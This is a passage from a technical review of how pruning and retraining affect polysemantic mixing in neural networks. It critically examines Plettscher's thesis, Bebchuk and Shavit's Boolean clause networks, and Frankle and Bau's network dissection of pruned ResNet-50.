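The neurons that survive pruning may already have held some of the lost ability. In the small networks of *On the creation of narrow AI*, 1,000 training steps restored a subtask after pruning but weren't enough to learn it from nothing, so some of its mechanism must have survived in the remaining neurons. The same study also tried to separate the subtasks before pruning, by training on the wanted one for 10,000 steps with a penalty that pushed all the weights of unneeded neurons towards zero. Further training after pruning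 then couldn't restore the unwanted subtask at any pruning ratio.

The researchers also pruned the language model Llama-3.2-1B and retrained it on Python code. After moderate retraining, it performed equally well whether they had removed random components or those with the smallest estimated effect on the loss for Python. They take this as a sign that the features for Python are spread widely across the model. If so, deleting a neuron weakens many features slightly, and retraining can strengthen what is left of them without moving any feature to a new neuron.

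## A direct test on networks with known features

Lo and colleagues removed neurons based on what those neurons encoded. In his 2024 bachelor's thesis at the FernUniversität in Hagen, Plettscher instead removed them based on the size of their input weights, then retrained the network and measured how mixed the remaining neurons were. Mixing mostly fell or stayed about the same as the pruning ratio increased, although he had expected it to rise.

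### Data with known features

Nobody has a full list of the features in a real dataset, so Plettscher generated artificial data with two auxiliary networks. The first, which he calls the Feature Model, has random weights between −1 and 1 and defines the features and the correct answers (labels). Each of its hidden neurons counts as a feature, and the neuron's activation is the feature's strength. The simplest version has 32 features in one hidden layer and two labels, each a weighted sum of all 32 features plus a constant. Other versions have two or three hidden layers, so that higher-level features depend on lower-level ones, as shapes in a picture depend on pixels.

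To make each example, he drew a random strength between 0 and 1 for some of the features and set the rest to zero. With 32 features, each was absent from between 60% and 80% of the examples, so an average example contained 9.6 features. An optimiser then searched for an input to the Feature Model that produced roughly these strengths, and the Feature Model's output supplied the labels.

The second auxiliary network is an encoder, which compresses the features before they reach the tested network. It is the first half of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. For 32 features, the encoder has a middle layer of 16 neurons and an output of ten numbers. The tested network has to predict the two labels from these ten numbers alone. Plettscher included this step because researchers often assume that real inputs contain more features than dimensions.

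The 32-feature experiments used 3,200 examples, 70% of them for training. The tested networks trained for 50 epochs with the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 0.001.

### A mixing score for each neuron

Plettscher considers a feature represented by a neuron if it significantly changes the neuron's activation, either up or down. To measure this, he uses the gradient ∂n/∂f_i, the rate at which the activation n changes with the strength of feature i. A neuron's mixing score is

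P = Σ|∂n/∂f_i| / max|∂n/∂f_j|

A neuron with gradients (0.8, 0.4, 0, 0) scores 1.2/0.8 = 1.5, because the second feature affects it half as much as the first. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1, and one that responds equally to 32 features scores 32. Many weak responses can also raise the score, so a neuron with one gradient of 1 and 31 gradients of 0.1 scores 4.1, about the same as a neuron that responds equally to four features.

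He also considered counting the gradients above a threshold, but any threshold would be arbitrary. Another option was entropy, which is low when a few features account for most of the response, but it can't distinguish a neuron that responds to one feature from one that responds to none.

Gradients in a ReLU network vary with the input, unlike those in a network with only linear activation functions, so Plettscher used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path between two inputs. His path ran from an input with no features to one with only feature i at full strength. Because only feature i changes along the path, the result is approximately the difference between the neuron's activations at the two ends.

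This tests each feature alone, although a typical training example in the 32-feature experiments contains about ten. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1.2), which is positive only when both features are strong. Neither feature alone changes its activation, so the neuron scores 0 even though it combines two features.

A second measure, total feature dimensionality, is meant to show how much of the full set of features the network represents. It divides each neuron's absolute gradients by their sum, so that each neuron's shares add up to 1. It then sums each feature's shares across all the hidden neurons, caps each total at 1 and averages the totals. For example, if six features are split into three separate pairs and each of three neurons represents one pair equally, every feature has a total of 0.5, so the measure is 0.5.

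### Six experiments, with and without dropout

Plettscher ranked the hidden neurons of all layers together and deleted the lowest-scoring ones with Torch-Pruning, a software library that removes neurons from the network instead of masking them. He did not prune the output neurons. He then trained each pruned network for another 50 epochs, the same number as in the original training. The pruning ratios are calculated from parameter counts.

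He ran two experiments with linear networks and four with ReLU networks. He repeated all six with dropout, which switches off each hidden neuron with probability one half at every training step. This encourages redundant encoding of features, because any neuron may be switched off.

The table shows how the average mixing score changed after he removed about 70% of the parameters. Where he gives no percentage, the table describes the result at the highest pruning ratios. Layer sizes run from inputs to outputs, and the numbers in brackets are the number of features at each level of the Feature Model.

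| Experiment | Features | Layer sizes | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear 1 | 32 | 10, 128, 32, 2 | No significant change | Small decrease, no clear trend |
| Linear 2 | 64 (32, 24, 8) | 10, 256, 64, 64, 2 | More than +5%, no clear trend | Slight decrease |
| ReLU 1 | 16 (12, 4) | 5, 64, 16, 16, 2 | No significant change | No significant change |
| ReLU 2 | 32 | 10, 128, 32, 2 | About −5% | −11% |
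| ReLU 3 | 64 (32, 24, 8) | 10, 256, 64, 64, 2 | Decrease | No trend |
| ReLU 4 | 128 (64, 48, 16) | 10, 512, 128, 128, 2 | Decrease | Decrease |

Of the twelve networks, seven became less mixed, one became more mixed and four showed no clear change. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would occur about 7% of the time. But the networks with and without dropout used the same data, so the results are not fully independent. Plettscher counts only five of the decreases as clear trends: Linear 2 with dropout, and both versions of ReLU 2 and ReLU 4.

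He concludes that pruning may reduce mixing under some conditions but that the results are inconclusive. He suggests two reasons for a decrease. The deleted neurons may have represented less relevant features, which the remaining neurons did not have to take over. Pruning may also reduce overfitting (learning accidental details of the training data), so that the network mainly represents the most relevant features.

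The first explanation matches the case in which retraining leaves weak features out. The second can apply only slightly to the linear networks, because a linear network with ten inputs and two outputs computes a function with only 20 weights and two constants, whatever its width. That leaves little room to overfit thousands of examples. Either explanation is hard to test on the ReLU networks, because Plettscher reports the loss only before pruning. For the same reason, it's unclear how well the pruned networks still did the task.

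### Mixing that the encoder makes unavoidable

Working through Plettscher's definitions and settings reveals problems he doesn't discuss. First, the encoder prevents neurons in the linear networks from becoming monosemantic.

In Linear 1, every hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the same ten inputs, even in the second hidden layer. If u is the list of ten weights and E_i is the list of ten numbers that feature i adds to the inputs at full strength, the neuron's gradient for that feature is u·E_i. Requiring this gradient to be zero for one feature puts one condition on u. Ten such conditions generally leave only u = 0, which means the neuron responds to nothing. A neuron with nonzero u can therefore generally have a zero gradient for at most nine of the 32 features, so it responds at least slightly to at least 23.

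An encoder could avoid this by keeping ten features and discarding the other 22. Coverage would then be at most 10/32, or 0.31, but Plettscher reports about 0.95.

Responding slightly to 23 features doesn't mean a score of 23, because the score gives weak responses less weight. But there is still a minimum. Let h_i be the fraction of feature i that the ten inputs preserve, from 0 for a feature that is lost to 1 for a feature that a neuron could isolate perfectly. These fractions add up to 10. If g_1 to g_32 are a neuron's gradients and g_k is the largest in size, then g_k² is at most h_k·Σg_i². Since no gradient is larger than g_k,

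P = Σ|g_i| / |g_k| ≥ Σg_i² / g_k² ≥ 1/h_k

If the encoder preserves all the features equally well, h is 10/32 and no neuron can score below 3.2. In Linear 2, with 64 features, the minimum is 6.4.

The practical range may be even narrower. With a random encoder and 32 features, a neuron tuned to one feature by least squares would score about 7.6, and a neuron with random weights would score about 11. A trained encoder may be less uniform than a random one, but changes of a few percent in the score don't show that neurons have moved much closer to encoding one feature each.

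Kong and colleagues avoid this problem in their logical task by giving every variable its own input. A neuron can then ignore a clause completely when its weights for that clause's four variables are zero. With Plettscher's encoder, the features overlap before they reach the first neuron. The limit isn't exact for the ReLU networks, but their encoders also compress between 3.2 and 12.8 features into each input.

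### A task that needs few neurons

The labels also do little to favor neurons that keep features separate. In Linear 1, each label is a weighted sum of nearly all 32 features, with weights spread evenly between −1 and 1. A neuron that computed a label perfectly would score about 16.5, so the most useful neuron for this task mixes many features.

No neuron could compute the label perfectly, though, because the encoder loses too much information. If a feature is present in 30% of examples with a uniformly random strength, its variance is 0.3/3 − 0.3²/4, or about 0.078. The squared weights average one third, so a label has an expected variance of about 32 × 0.078/3 = 0.83, which is also the mean squared error of a network that always guesses the average label. Plettscher's trained network had an error of about 0.6, so it explained about a quarter of the variance.

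This is close to the best the encoder allows. Ten inputs that preserve all 32 features equally well retain 10/32 of the variation, which leaves an error of 0.57. Plettscher wanted an unpruned network that predicted the labels accurately, and his check was that the loss had stopped falling, but most of the variation was still unexplained when it did.

A linear network also needs only two neurons per hidden layer to compute the best possible answer, because its two outputs depend on only two weighted sums of the inputs. Even with 70% of its parameters removed, the network can stay accurate without sharing neurons, so the linear experiments don't create the shortage of neurons that was supposed to increase mixing.

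The experiments with several levels of features have a related problem. The Feature Model computes the labels from its last hidden layer, which holds only 8 of the 64 features in Linear 2 and ReLU 3, and 16 of the 128 in ReLU 4. A network that estimated those few features well could predict the labels without the rest, so retraining would probably do little to rebuild any others that pruning removed.

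The features at different levels are not independent either. The strengths in the first hidden layer determine the strengths in the layers above, so the optimiser can't generally match a list in which all the strengths are drawn at random. If the encoder compresses the original list, the tested network gets features that don't quite match the labels. If it compresses the strengths the optimiser reached, the features are less independent than intended. Plettscher's description is compatible with both. In either case, computing the mixing score involves turning on one feature while every other is at zero, which may be impossible for a high-level feature that depends on lower ones.

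### High coverage with little meaning

Plettscher used coverage to check that the unpruned networks represented most of the features. They all scored 0.95 or more, but this is easy to achieve with so many neurons. Linear 1 has 160 hidden neurons, and each neuron's shares add up to 1, so the 32 features receive an average of 5 each before the cap. If every neuron responded equally to all 32 features, coverage would be 1 and the average mixing score would be 32, both the highest possible.

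The average before the cap is 5 or 6 in all six experiments. A value near 1 rules out an encoder that discards most features, but it doesn't show that the network can tell the features apart or that it uses them.

Plettscher also multiplied the mixing scores by coverage to see whether this changed the trends after pruning, and it made little difference. If coverage stays close to 1, this barely changes the scores, so the test provides little extra evidence.

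### Which neurons did pruning remove?

Plettscher gives the share of parameters removed but not the layer sizes that remained. The same share can correspond to very different networks. The network in Linear 1 and ReLU 2 has 5,602 parameters. Deleting a neuron from its first hidden layer removes 43 of them (ten input weights, a bias and 32 output weights), while deleting one from the second removes 131. Each of these changes would remove about 70% of the parameters:

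| Neurons removed | Hidden layers left | Share of hidden neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
| 91 from the first layer | 37 and 32 | 57% |
| 68 from the first layer and 16 from the second | 60 and 16 | 53% |
| 30 from the second layer | 128 and 2 | 19% |

In the first case, both layers still have at least as many neurons as there are features, so the pigeonhole argument gives no reason to expect more mixing. In the last case, all the information has to pass through two neurons, so a change of −5% would mean something different there than in the first case.

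Starting weights are smaller in the second layer, so a global ranking could have removed its neurons first, but training may have changed the order. In his thesis, Plettscher mentions a rise in mixing in Linear 1 after he had removed about 1.5% of the parameters. Two first-layer neurons account for that share, while a single second-layer neuron accounts for 2.3%, so if the figure is accurate, the first neurons removed were in the first layer. This doesn't show which layer had lost more neurons by the time pruning reached 70%.

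### Averages that fall without any neuron changing

The main result is a change in the average score, but pruning can change an average just by removing some of the neurons. Suppose four neurons score 2, 2, 4 and 4. If the magnitude rule deletes the two that score 4, the average falls from 3 to 2, although the remaining neurons respond to the same features as before. If it deletes the other two, the average rises to 4.

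The same can happen between layers. Suppose the 128 neurons in the first hidden layer score 8 on average and the 32 in the second score 6, so the overall average is 7.6. If pruning removes 91 neurons from the first layer that also average 8, the overall average falls by 7%, to 7.07. This decrease is within the range of the changes Plettscher found, even though neither layer's average has changed.

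He plotted the layers separately for the two linear experiments, and they followed similar curves, so a shift in the balance between layers is less likely to explain those results. He says the layers generally changed in similar ways, but he shows no separate curves for the ReLU networks, where most of the decreases occurred.

ReLU networks can also contain neurons that don't respond to any single feature. Plettscher gives such a neuron a score of 0. If the average includes these neurons, four neurons with scores of 6, 6, 6 and 0 average 4.5, and deleting the silent neuron raises the average to 6. If the silent neuron is kept and retraining silences another, the average falls to 3. The network would then appear less mixed, even though the neurons that still respond are as mixed as before.

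Measuring the survivors immediately after pruning would separate these effects. The difference in average score between all the neurons and the future survivors in the unpruned network shows the effect of selection. Deleting first-layer neurons can change the scores of second-layer neurons, which lose some of their inputs. Any later change in a survivor's score comes from retraining. Plettscher reports no measurement between pruning and retraining, so a fall in his average could come from any of these steps.

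### Dropout and changes during training

Dropout should make a network easier to prune. In PyTorch, which Plettscher used, dropout at a rate of one half doubles the activations of the neurons it leaves on. If one neuron contributes 1 to the next neuron's sum, dropout makes that contribution either 0 or 2, with a variance of 1. If four neurons contribute 0.25 each, the average sum is the same but the variance is 0.25. Dropout therefore favours spreading the same information over several neurons. When pruning deletes one of them, the others still carry that information, so retraining has less to restore.

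This would suggest smaller changes after pruning, but the results don't consistently show that. In ReLU 2, the decrease was about twice as large with dropout as without it. In ReLU 3, only the network without dropout showed a decrease. Plettscher concludes that dropout had little effect on the direction of change, although in Linear 2 mixing rose overall without dropout and fell slightly with it. Each comparison uses two separately trained networks, so their random starting weights could also explain some of the difference.

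Mixing also changed during the original training, before any pruning. In ReLU 3, it rose by about 6% without dropout and fell by around 19% with dropout. In Linear 1, it fell by about 2% without dropout. Plettscher found that training often reduced mixing until it leveled off, but mixing rose in both versions of ReLU 2.

These changes matter because every pruned network was trained for another 50 epochs. In ReLU 4, mixing rose in the first half of the original training and fell in the second, so the extra training could account for some of the later decrease. This explanation works less well for ReLU 2 and for ReLU 3 without dropout, where mixing rose during the original training but was lower after heavy pruning.

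Plettscher doesn't report an unpruned network trained for another 50 epochs, which would show how much further training changes mixing without pruning. The lightly pruned networks are a partial substitute, since they had the same amount of retraining as the heavily pruned ones. A steady fall in mixing from light to heavy pruning therefore can't come from the extra epochs alone, though it could still come from which neurons were removed.

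### Too few runs to judge small changes

Plettscher doesn't report repeating any experiment with different random starting weights, and his curves suggest that the random variation may be large. In Linear 2 without dropout, mixing fell by around 7% between pruning ratios of 16% and 18%. Those ratios differ by about 470 parameters, or fewer than ten of the original 384 hidden neurons. Such a small difference in size probably wouldn't consistently change the average that much, so some of the drop is likely noise. If so, a single change of 5% in either direction is weak evidence. The 11% decrease in ReLU 2 is stronger evidence, but it also comes from one network.

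Other researchers have done more to separate real effects from chance. *On the creation of narrow AI* includes pruning curves for several random seeds and network widths. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) calibrated their mixing score against chance and checked it across random seeds. Their score is high when the images that most activate a neuron form distinct groups, the groups match labelled categories and their descriptions differ in meaning. On ResNet-50, they found much more mixing in later layers than in earlier ones. Plettscher didn't correct his score for chance, so it's unclear whether his unpruned networks were less mixed than networks with random weights would be.

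He also does not report training a network of the pruned size from scratch. If such a network were just as mixed, the result would depend on the layer sizes and the task, and the neurons that pruning kept would have no lasting effect. A comparison with random deletion would be needed to show whether the magnitude rule itself matters. Both tests require knowing the layer sizes left after pruning, so that the new networks can match them. They would take little compute, since the largest network in the thesis has only about 88,000 parameters.

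## Boolean networks whose features can be read from the weights

Plettscher's encoder gave his networks fewer inputs than features, which made it hard for a neuron to isolate a single feature. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) also mixed the inputs before they reached the hidden layer, but kept the number of inputs the same. A single matrix multiplication is then enough to find which features each neuron responds to. They pruned single weights instead of neurons, usually reset the surviving weights to their starting values before retraining, and worked mostly with 16 or 32 hidden neurons. After pruning and retraining, the average number of features per neuron had barely changed, although about half of the original neuron-feature pairings had disappeared.

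### Detecting a clause

The task is close to the one on which Kong and colleagues split neurons. The network must determine whether all four variables in at least one clause are true, and each clause counts as a feature. Bebchuk and Shavit describe their formulas as "read-once", meaning that no two clauses share a variable, but some clauses in their main example do share variables.

An embedding matrix C₀ mixes the variables, standing in for the earlier layers of a deeper network, and each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the mixed values. If W₁ holds the neurons' input weights, the product C₁ = W₁C₀ gives each neuron's effective weight on each original variable.

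The patterns to look for in C₁ come from Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, who call them codes. If a neuron has a positive output weight, its code for a clause is four positive effective weights, or 4P. With four weights of 1 and a bias of −3, for example, the neuron fires only when all four variables are 1. (Bebchuk and Shavit give −1 as the bias that makes this exact, but the neuron would then fire for any two.)

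A neuron with a negative output weight pushes the answer towards no. Its code has three negative weights and one positive weight, or 3N1P. In an example from Adler and colleagues, the weights are −1, −1, −1 and 2, and the bias is 1. If only the fourth variable is true, the activation is 3. Each further true variable lowers it by 1, so the neuron outputs 0 when all four are true and the clause is satisfied. It therefore counteracts false positives from partly satisfied clauses.

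### Why one weight affects every clause

Take a single clause and a 4×4 Hadamard embedding, a matrix of +1s and −1s whose rows are at right angles to each other. A neuron has input weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and −0.2. The table shows what each of them adds to the neuron's effective weights:

| Input weight | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
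| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Effective weight | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

The weight on x₄ has the wrong sign, so the neuron doesn't have a 4P code. If we keep only the largest input weight, all four effective weights become 0.5 and the neuron has the code without any training.

Weight size can also be misleading. Each of the three smaller weights raises the effective weights of two variables by as much as it lowers those of the other two, so none of them changes the sum. If the first weight were 0.15 instead of 0.5, the whole sum would still come from it, but pruning by magnitude would remove it first. Adler and colleagues likewise warn that a neuron's largest raw weights can misrepresent what it does.

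When there are several clauses, deleting one weight changes the neuron's response to all of them. Suppose one embedded number is the sum of the eight variables in clauses A and B, and another is the sum of A's variables minus the sum of B's. A neuron with weights of 0.4 and 0.3 on these numbers has effective weights of 0.7 on A's variables and 0.1 on B's. Deleting the 0.3 weight leaves an effective weight of 0.4 on all eight variables, so the neuron, which responded mainly to A, now responds equally to both clauses. If each clause counts as one feature, Plettscher's mixing score rises from 1.14 to 2. In a neuron with more weights, a deletion can also reduce mixing.

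Deleting a whole neuron has no such side effect on the rest of its layer. With a Hadamard embedding, a neuron with small input weights also has small effective weights overall. Its magnitude score therefore roughly indicates how strongly it responds to the variables, but not how many clauses it mixes.

### One network through the pruning cycle

Bebchuk and Shavit follow one network in detail, using a mask that keeps the 25% of first-layer weights that were largest after training.

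| First-layer weights | Accuracy | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| All, trained values | 0.978 | Clear 4P and 3N1P codes |
| Largest 25%, trained values | 0.725 | Fewer |
| Same 25%, starting values | 0.856 | Many more than in the full untrained network |
| Same 25%, after retraining | 0.963 | More again |

The fall to 0.725 shows that the small weights mattered collectively. Large and small weights had formed the codes together, so removing three quarters of them changed the effective weights throughout the layer. The biases suited the sums before pruning, so they may have added to the damage.

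It's more surprising that the same mask did better on the starting values than on the trained ones. The full untrained network had few codes, and masking alone created many, as in the four-weight example. How good 0.856 is depends on how often the correct answer is yes, which Bebchuk and Shavit don't state. If half the answers are yes, as in Kong and colleagues' data, guessing would give 0.5.

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, had already found that masking can improve an untrained network. Their network for recognising handwritten digits went from about 10% accuracy to nearly 40% when they kept only the weights that would be largest after training. They explained this as a form of training, because the mask tends to zero out weights that training would move toward zero anyway. Bebchuk and Shavit add an account of what happens to the features.

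Bebchuk and Shavit's mask lost part of its advantage over other masks when the network was given new random starting values. When they chose masks early in training, ranking neuron–clause pairs by how close they were to a code recovered more codes than ranking weights by size, though the gain in accuracy was small. Weight size became a better guide later, which they attribute to training gradually enlarging the weights that support codes.

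### Codes per neuron

Another of their experiments gives the clearest figures on mixing. They removed half of the first-layer weights from networks with 16 inputs and 32 hidden neurons. They chose the weights with a score modelled on Optimal Brain Surgeon, which estimates how much each deletion would raise the error, rather than by magnitude. The table gives averages over five random seeds and three embeddings, and its last column is the total divided by the number of neurons.

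| Network | Accuracy | Total codes | Codes per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 neurons, unpruned | 0.771 | 105.5 | 3.3 |
| Pruned, before retraining | 0.761 | 112.1 | 3.5 |
| Pruned and fine-tuned | 0.790 | 118.6 | 3.7 |
| Pruned, rewound to the start and retrained | 0.767 | 106.9 | 3.3 |
| Pruned, rewound to epoch 10 and retrained | 0.769 | 104.5 | 3.3 |
| Random half of the weights removed before training | 0.736 | 97.8 | 3.1 |
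| 16 neurons, unpruned | 0.707 | 46.3 | 2.9 |

Rewinding and retraining did not change the average. Fine-tuning raised it by 12%, and half of that increase was present before retraining. For the networks with 32 neurons, the standard errors are between five and seven codes, so an increase of 13 codes may be partly due to chance. The fine-tuned networks had also trained for longer than the unpruned ones.

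The averages don't show that many of the codes changed. Immediately after pruning, before retraining began, about 63% of the original codes were still on the same neurons. Pruning had destroyed roughly 40 codes and created about 46 others.

Of the networks tested, those with 16 neurons most closely resemble a layer that has lost half its neurons. They had less than half as many codes in total as networks twice as wide, and slightly fewer per neuron, so the narrower layer didn't encode more clauses in each neuron. Bebchuk and Shavit trained these networks at that width from the start, so retraining a pruned layer could give a different result. In layers of up to 256 neurons, the total number of codes grew with width, but they also increased the number of clauses in proportion.

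Counting codes probably overstates mixing. For a given clause, random signs produce a 4P pattern with probability 1/16 and a 3N1P pattern with probability 4/16. If half of the neurons have positive output weights, the average is 1.25 codes per neuron with eight clauses and 2.5 with sixteen, the two clause counts used in most of the paper's examples. The actual chance level should be lower, because the effective weights must also reach a minimum size, but some of the codes in the table may still be accidental.

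Shared variables also raise the count. Sixteen variables are enough for only four clauses with no variables in common, so a task with eight or more clauses must reuse some variables. A neuron with positive weights on the variables of one clause then already has some of the weights it needs to encode another clause that shares those variables, so the two features are somewhat related.

The pruning method may also have kept the average stable, because it left every neuron with the same share of its input weights. Ranking weights across the whole layer could have removed most of some neurons' connections while others kept theirs.

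### Crowded neurons

Before training, many neuron–clause pairs are already codes or have only one wrong sign. Training turns some of these pairs into lasting codes and rejects others. Bebchuk and Shavit found that rejection was more likely on neurons that had many of these pairs. They interpret this as competition, since every clause a neuron responds to can interfere with the others.

Part of the pattern could have a different cause. Of the 16 possible sign patterns for a clause, 11 are within one sign of a 3N1P code, but five are within one sign of 4P. Neurons with negative output weights therefore tend to look more crowded. If near-codes on these neurons fail more often for some other reason, rejection will rise with crowding even without competition. Comparing only neurons whose output weights have the same sign would rule this out.

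If competition is the cause, retraining after neuron pruning should tend to rebuild lost clauses on the remaining neurons with the fewest codes. Mixing would then be more even across the layer, and fewer neurons would respond to a single clause. But the evidence on crowding comes from training full networks, and Bebchuk and Shavit didn't test retraining after removing neurons.

### Codes that reappear on another neuron

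In the network Bebchuk and Shavit follow in detail, the masked starting weights gave neuron 2 a 4P code for the clause with variables 2, 5, 7 and 12. If it had stayed, neuron 2 would have ended up with four 4P codes. During retraining, the code disappeared from neuron 2, leaving it with three, and appeared on neuron 5. Bebchuk and Shavit interpret this as reducing the load on an overloaded neuron, though a single case can't establish the reason.

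They compared two measures of recovery to study such moves more widely. Same-site recall is the share of the original network's codes that the retrained network has on the same neuron. Family recall also counts a code if it appears on any other neuron. In the experiment with half of the weights removed, same-site recall was 53% after rewinding to the start, compared with 20% for a random mask. Family recall was higher than same-site recall wherever they compared the two. They take this as evidence that retraining preserves features while moving them between neurons.

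The gap between family recall and same-site recall is weak evidence that codes relocate. Family recall can never be the lower of the two, because a code that stays on its neuron counts towards both. It can also be high by chance. Among 16 neurons with positive output weights and random signs, at least one has a 4P pattern for a given clause 64% of the time, if the size of the weights is ignored. And if three neurons carried the same code before pruning and only one keeps it, family recall counts all three codes as recovered even though none has moved.

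There is better evidence that retraining mostly finishes codes that are already nearly complete. Of the neuron–clause pairs that ended up as codes after rewinding to the start, 69% had at most one wrong sign before retraining, compared with 37% of all pairs. With a random mask, the share was 55%. A deleted neuron's clause may therefore be easiest to rebuild on a surviving neuron that already responds to most of the clause's variables.

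*The Feature-Space Alignment Hypothesis for Neural Network Sparsity* (2026) reports that accuracy collapses under standard pruning when the effective weights diverge from those of the unpruned network. On both logical and image tasks, sparse weights chosen to preserve the original features recovered performance at pruning ratios where standard pruning failed, with the same amount of retraining. However, features can sometimes change with little loss of accuracy. Bebchuk and Shavit's rewound networks lost nearly half of their original neuron–clause pairings but were only 0.4 percentage points less accurate than the unpruned networks.

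## Neurons that match a concept in pruned image classifiers

Bebchuk and Shavit could read features off the weights of their logical networks, but nobody can do this in a real image classifier. Researchers instead check whether a neuron's strongest responses match something people have labelled in pictures. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) counted the neurons that pass this test. The number hardly changed until pruning had removed more than four fifths of the weights, and most later studies of pruning and interpretability cite this result. But a neuron needs only one match to pass, so we can learn little from the count about what else the neuron responds to.

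### Network dissection

The test comes from *Network Dissection* by Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017). It uses Broden, a large collection of pictures with labels for more than a thousand concepts, including colours, textures, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark individual pixels.

For each picture, a convolutional neuron produces a map of activations. The researchers find the threshold that only 0.5% of the neuron's activations exceed, enlarge each map to the size of its picture and mark the region M above the threshold. They then compare M with the region L that has a given label:

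IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

This ratio, the intersection over union, is the area in both regions divided by the area in at least one of them, with each area summed over all the pictures before dividing. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector of a concept if the ratio was above 0.04. Frankle and Bau used a threshold of 0.05 and called such a neuron interpretable.

Both thresholds are low. Suppose a neuron's marked regions cover 1,000 pixels, the label "dog" also covers 1,000, and 100 pixels are in both. The ratio is 100/1,900, or 0.053, so the neuron counts as a dog detector even though 90% of its strongest responses fall outside the label.

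The ratio also depends on how common a concept is. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers about 9% of the pixels. A neuron's marked region covers only about 0.5%. Even a neuron that fires only on a colour of average frequency would therefore score about 0.055, and a detector of a much more common colour could not pass the threshold.

Bau and colleagues asked people whether the labels described the picture regions that most activated each neuron. For neurons that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, but only 37% in the first. They accepted 91% of the labels written by other people in the last layer and 82% in the first.

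Another of their experiments shows that the method can detect some kinds of mixing. They replaced the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random combinations of them, chosen so that the layer kept exactly the same information. The number of different concepts with a matching neuron fell by 80%. This is a larger version of the example with two features rotated 45 degrees from their neurons. So if the count stays steady after pruning, the features have not been thoroughly mixed across neurons.

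### Pruning a ResNet-50

Frankle and Bau considered whether pruning might leave the number of interpretable neurons unchanged, increase it by removing parts that obscure what the network does, or reduce it by forcing the network to compress its concepts.

They trained three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet from different starting values. In each round they removed 20% of the remaining weights, rewound the rest to an early point in training and trained the network again. They evidently removed the weights with the lowest magnitudes. They write at one point that they removed those with the highest, but they cite earlier work that removed the smallest weights and later call their method magnitude pruning.

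After each round of pruning, Frankle and Bau dissected the 2,048 neurons in the last group of layers, where they expected to find detectors of objects and scenes. Through eight rounds, which left 16.8% of the weights, the networks stayed as accurate as before pruning and kept about as many interpretable neurons, matching about as many different concepts. After that, accuracy and both counts declined together. In their abstract, Frankle and Bau say the counts held until more than 90% of the weights were gone, but their results show a gradual decline starting after 83%.

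They also checked whether the same neurons stayed interpretable. After ten rounds, with 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable neurons were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept, which works out to about 56% of the original pairings of neuron and concept. Bebchuk and Shavit found a similar share, 53%, in their much smaller rewound networks.

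The number of interpretable neurons had fallen only a little by then, so newly interpretable neurons must have replaced many of those that had stopped being interpretable. It is unclear how much of this turnover came from pruning, because Frankle and Bau don't report what happens when an unpruned network is rewound to the same point and retrained with its images in a different order.

In the one network with results broken down by concept type, matches for scenes and objects changed more from round to round than matches for simpler concepts. Matches for scenes and objects were also more likely to disappear under extreme pruning.

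Frankle and Bau concluded that pruning does not change interpretability until it also reduces accuracy. But their pruning left all 2,048 neurons in place, so the experiment did not test whether a shortage of neurons forces features to share them. They warn that removing whole filters could have quite different effects. The network might become less interpretable because it has less room for intermediate concepts. If the removed filters were never needed, the number of interpretable neurons would stay the same and their share would rise. For example, if 1,000 of the 2,048 neurons were interpretable, removing 500 of the others would raise the share from 49% to 65%, even though the remaining neurons had not changed.

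They also warn that ordinary fine-tuning, which keeps a network closer to the features it already had, might give a different result.

### What a steady count can hide

Network dissection gives each neuron only its best-matching label. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron may detect several concepts and that a concept missing from Broden can't count towards the neuron's score.

Suppose a neuron's marked region covers 1,000 pixels, all on dogs, and the dog label covers the same pixels. The ratio of their overlap to their combined area is 1. If pruning and retraining then split the region evenly between dogs and an equally common unrelated concept, the ratio for each is 500/1,500, or 0.33. With ten such concepts, the ratio for each is 0.053. Plettscher's mixing score would rise from 1 to 10 if the neuron went from responding to one feature to responding equally to ten, but Frankle and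 Bau's method would still count the neuron as interpretable, possibly with the same label.

Neurons in real networks combine concepts. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) describes neurons with logical combinations of up to ten labels instead of a single one. One neuron that seemed to detect bullrings turned out to detect fields in general. The researchers inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons and found that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% fired for at least some unrelated ones. Whether a neuron is given one label or two therefore doesn't establish whether it mixes unrelated concepts.

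*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises further objections to network dissection. Even the best examples that Bau and colleagues show have a ratio of at most 0.3. In the ResNet they tested, only a small fraction of neurons passed the 0.04 threshold for any concept, while as many as 37 matched "airplane". A match also doesn't show that the network uses the neuron for that concept. Testing this would require removing the neuron and measuring the effect.

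A score designed to detect several concepts in one neuron, such as Gupta and Kumar's, would be more informative, but they applied theirs to an unpruned ResNet-50. Frankle and Bau's count therefore does not show whether the neurons in their pruned networks were more, less or equally mixed.

### Matches in networks with random weights

Pruning can also create matches when the remaining weights have random, untrained values. In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in eight stages. At each stage they trained it for 160 epochs, removed 40% of the weights and reset the rest to their original random values. If each stage removed 40% of what remained, about 1.7% of the weights were left at the end. Accuracy after training fell from 94.32% to 91.18%.

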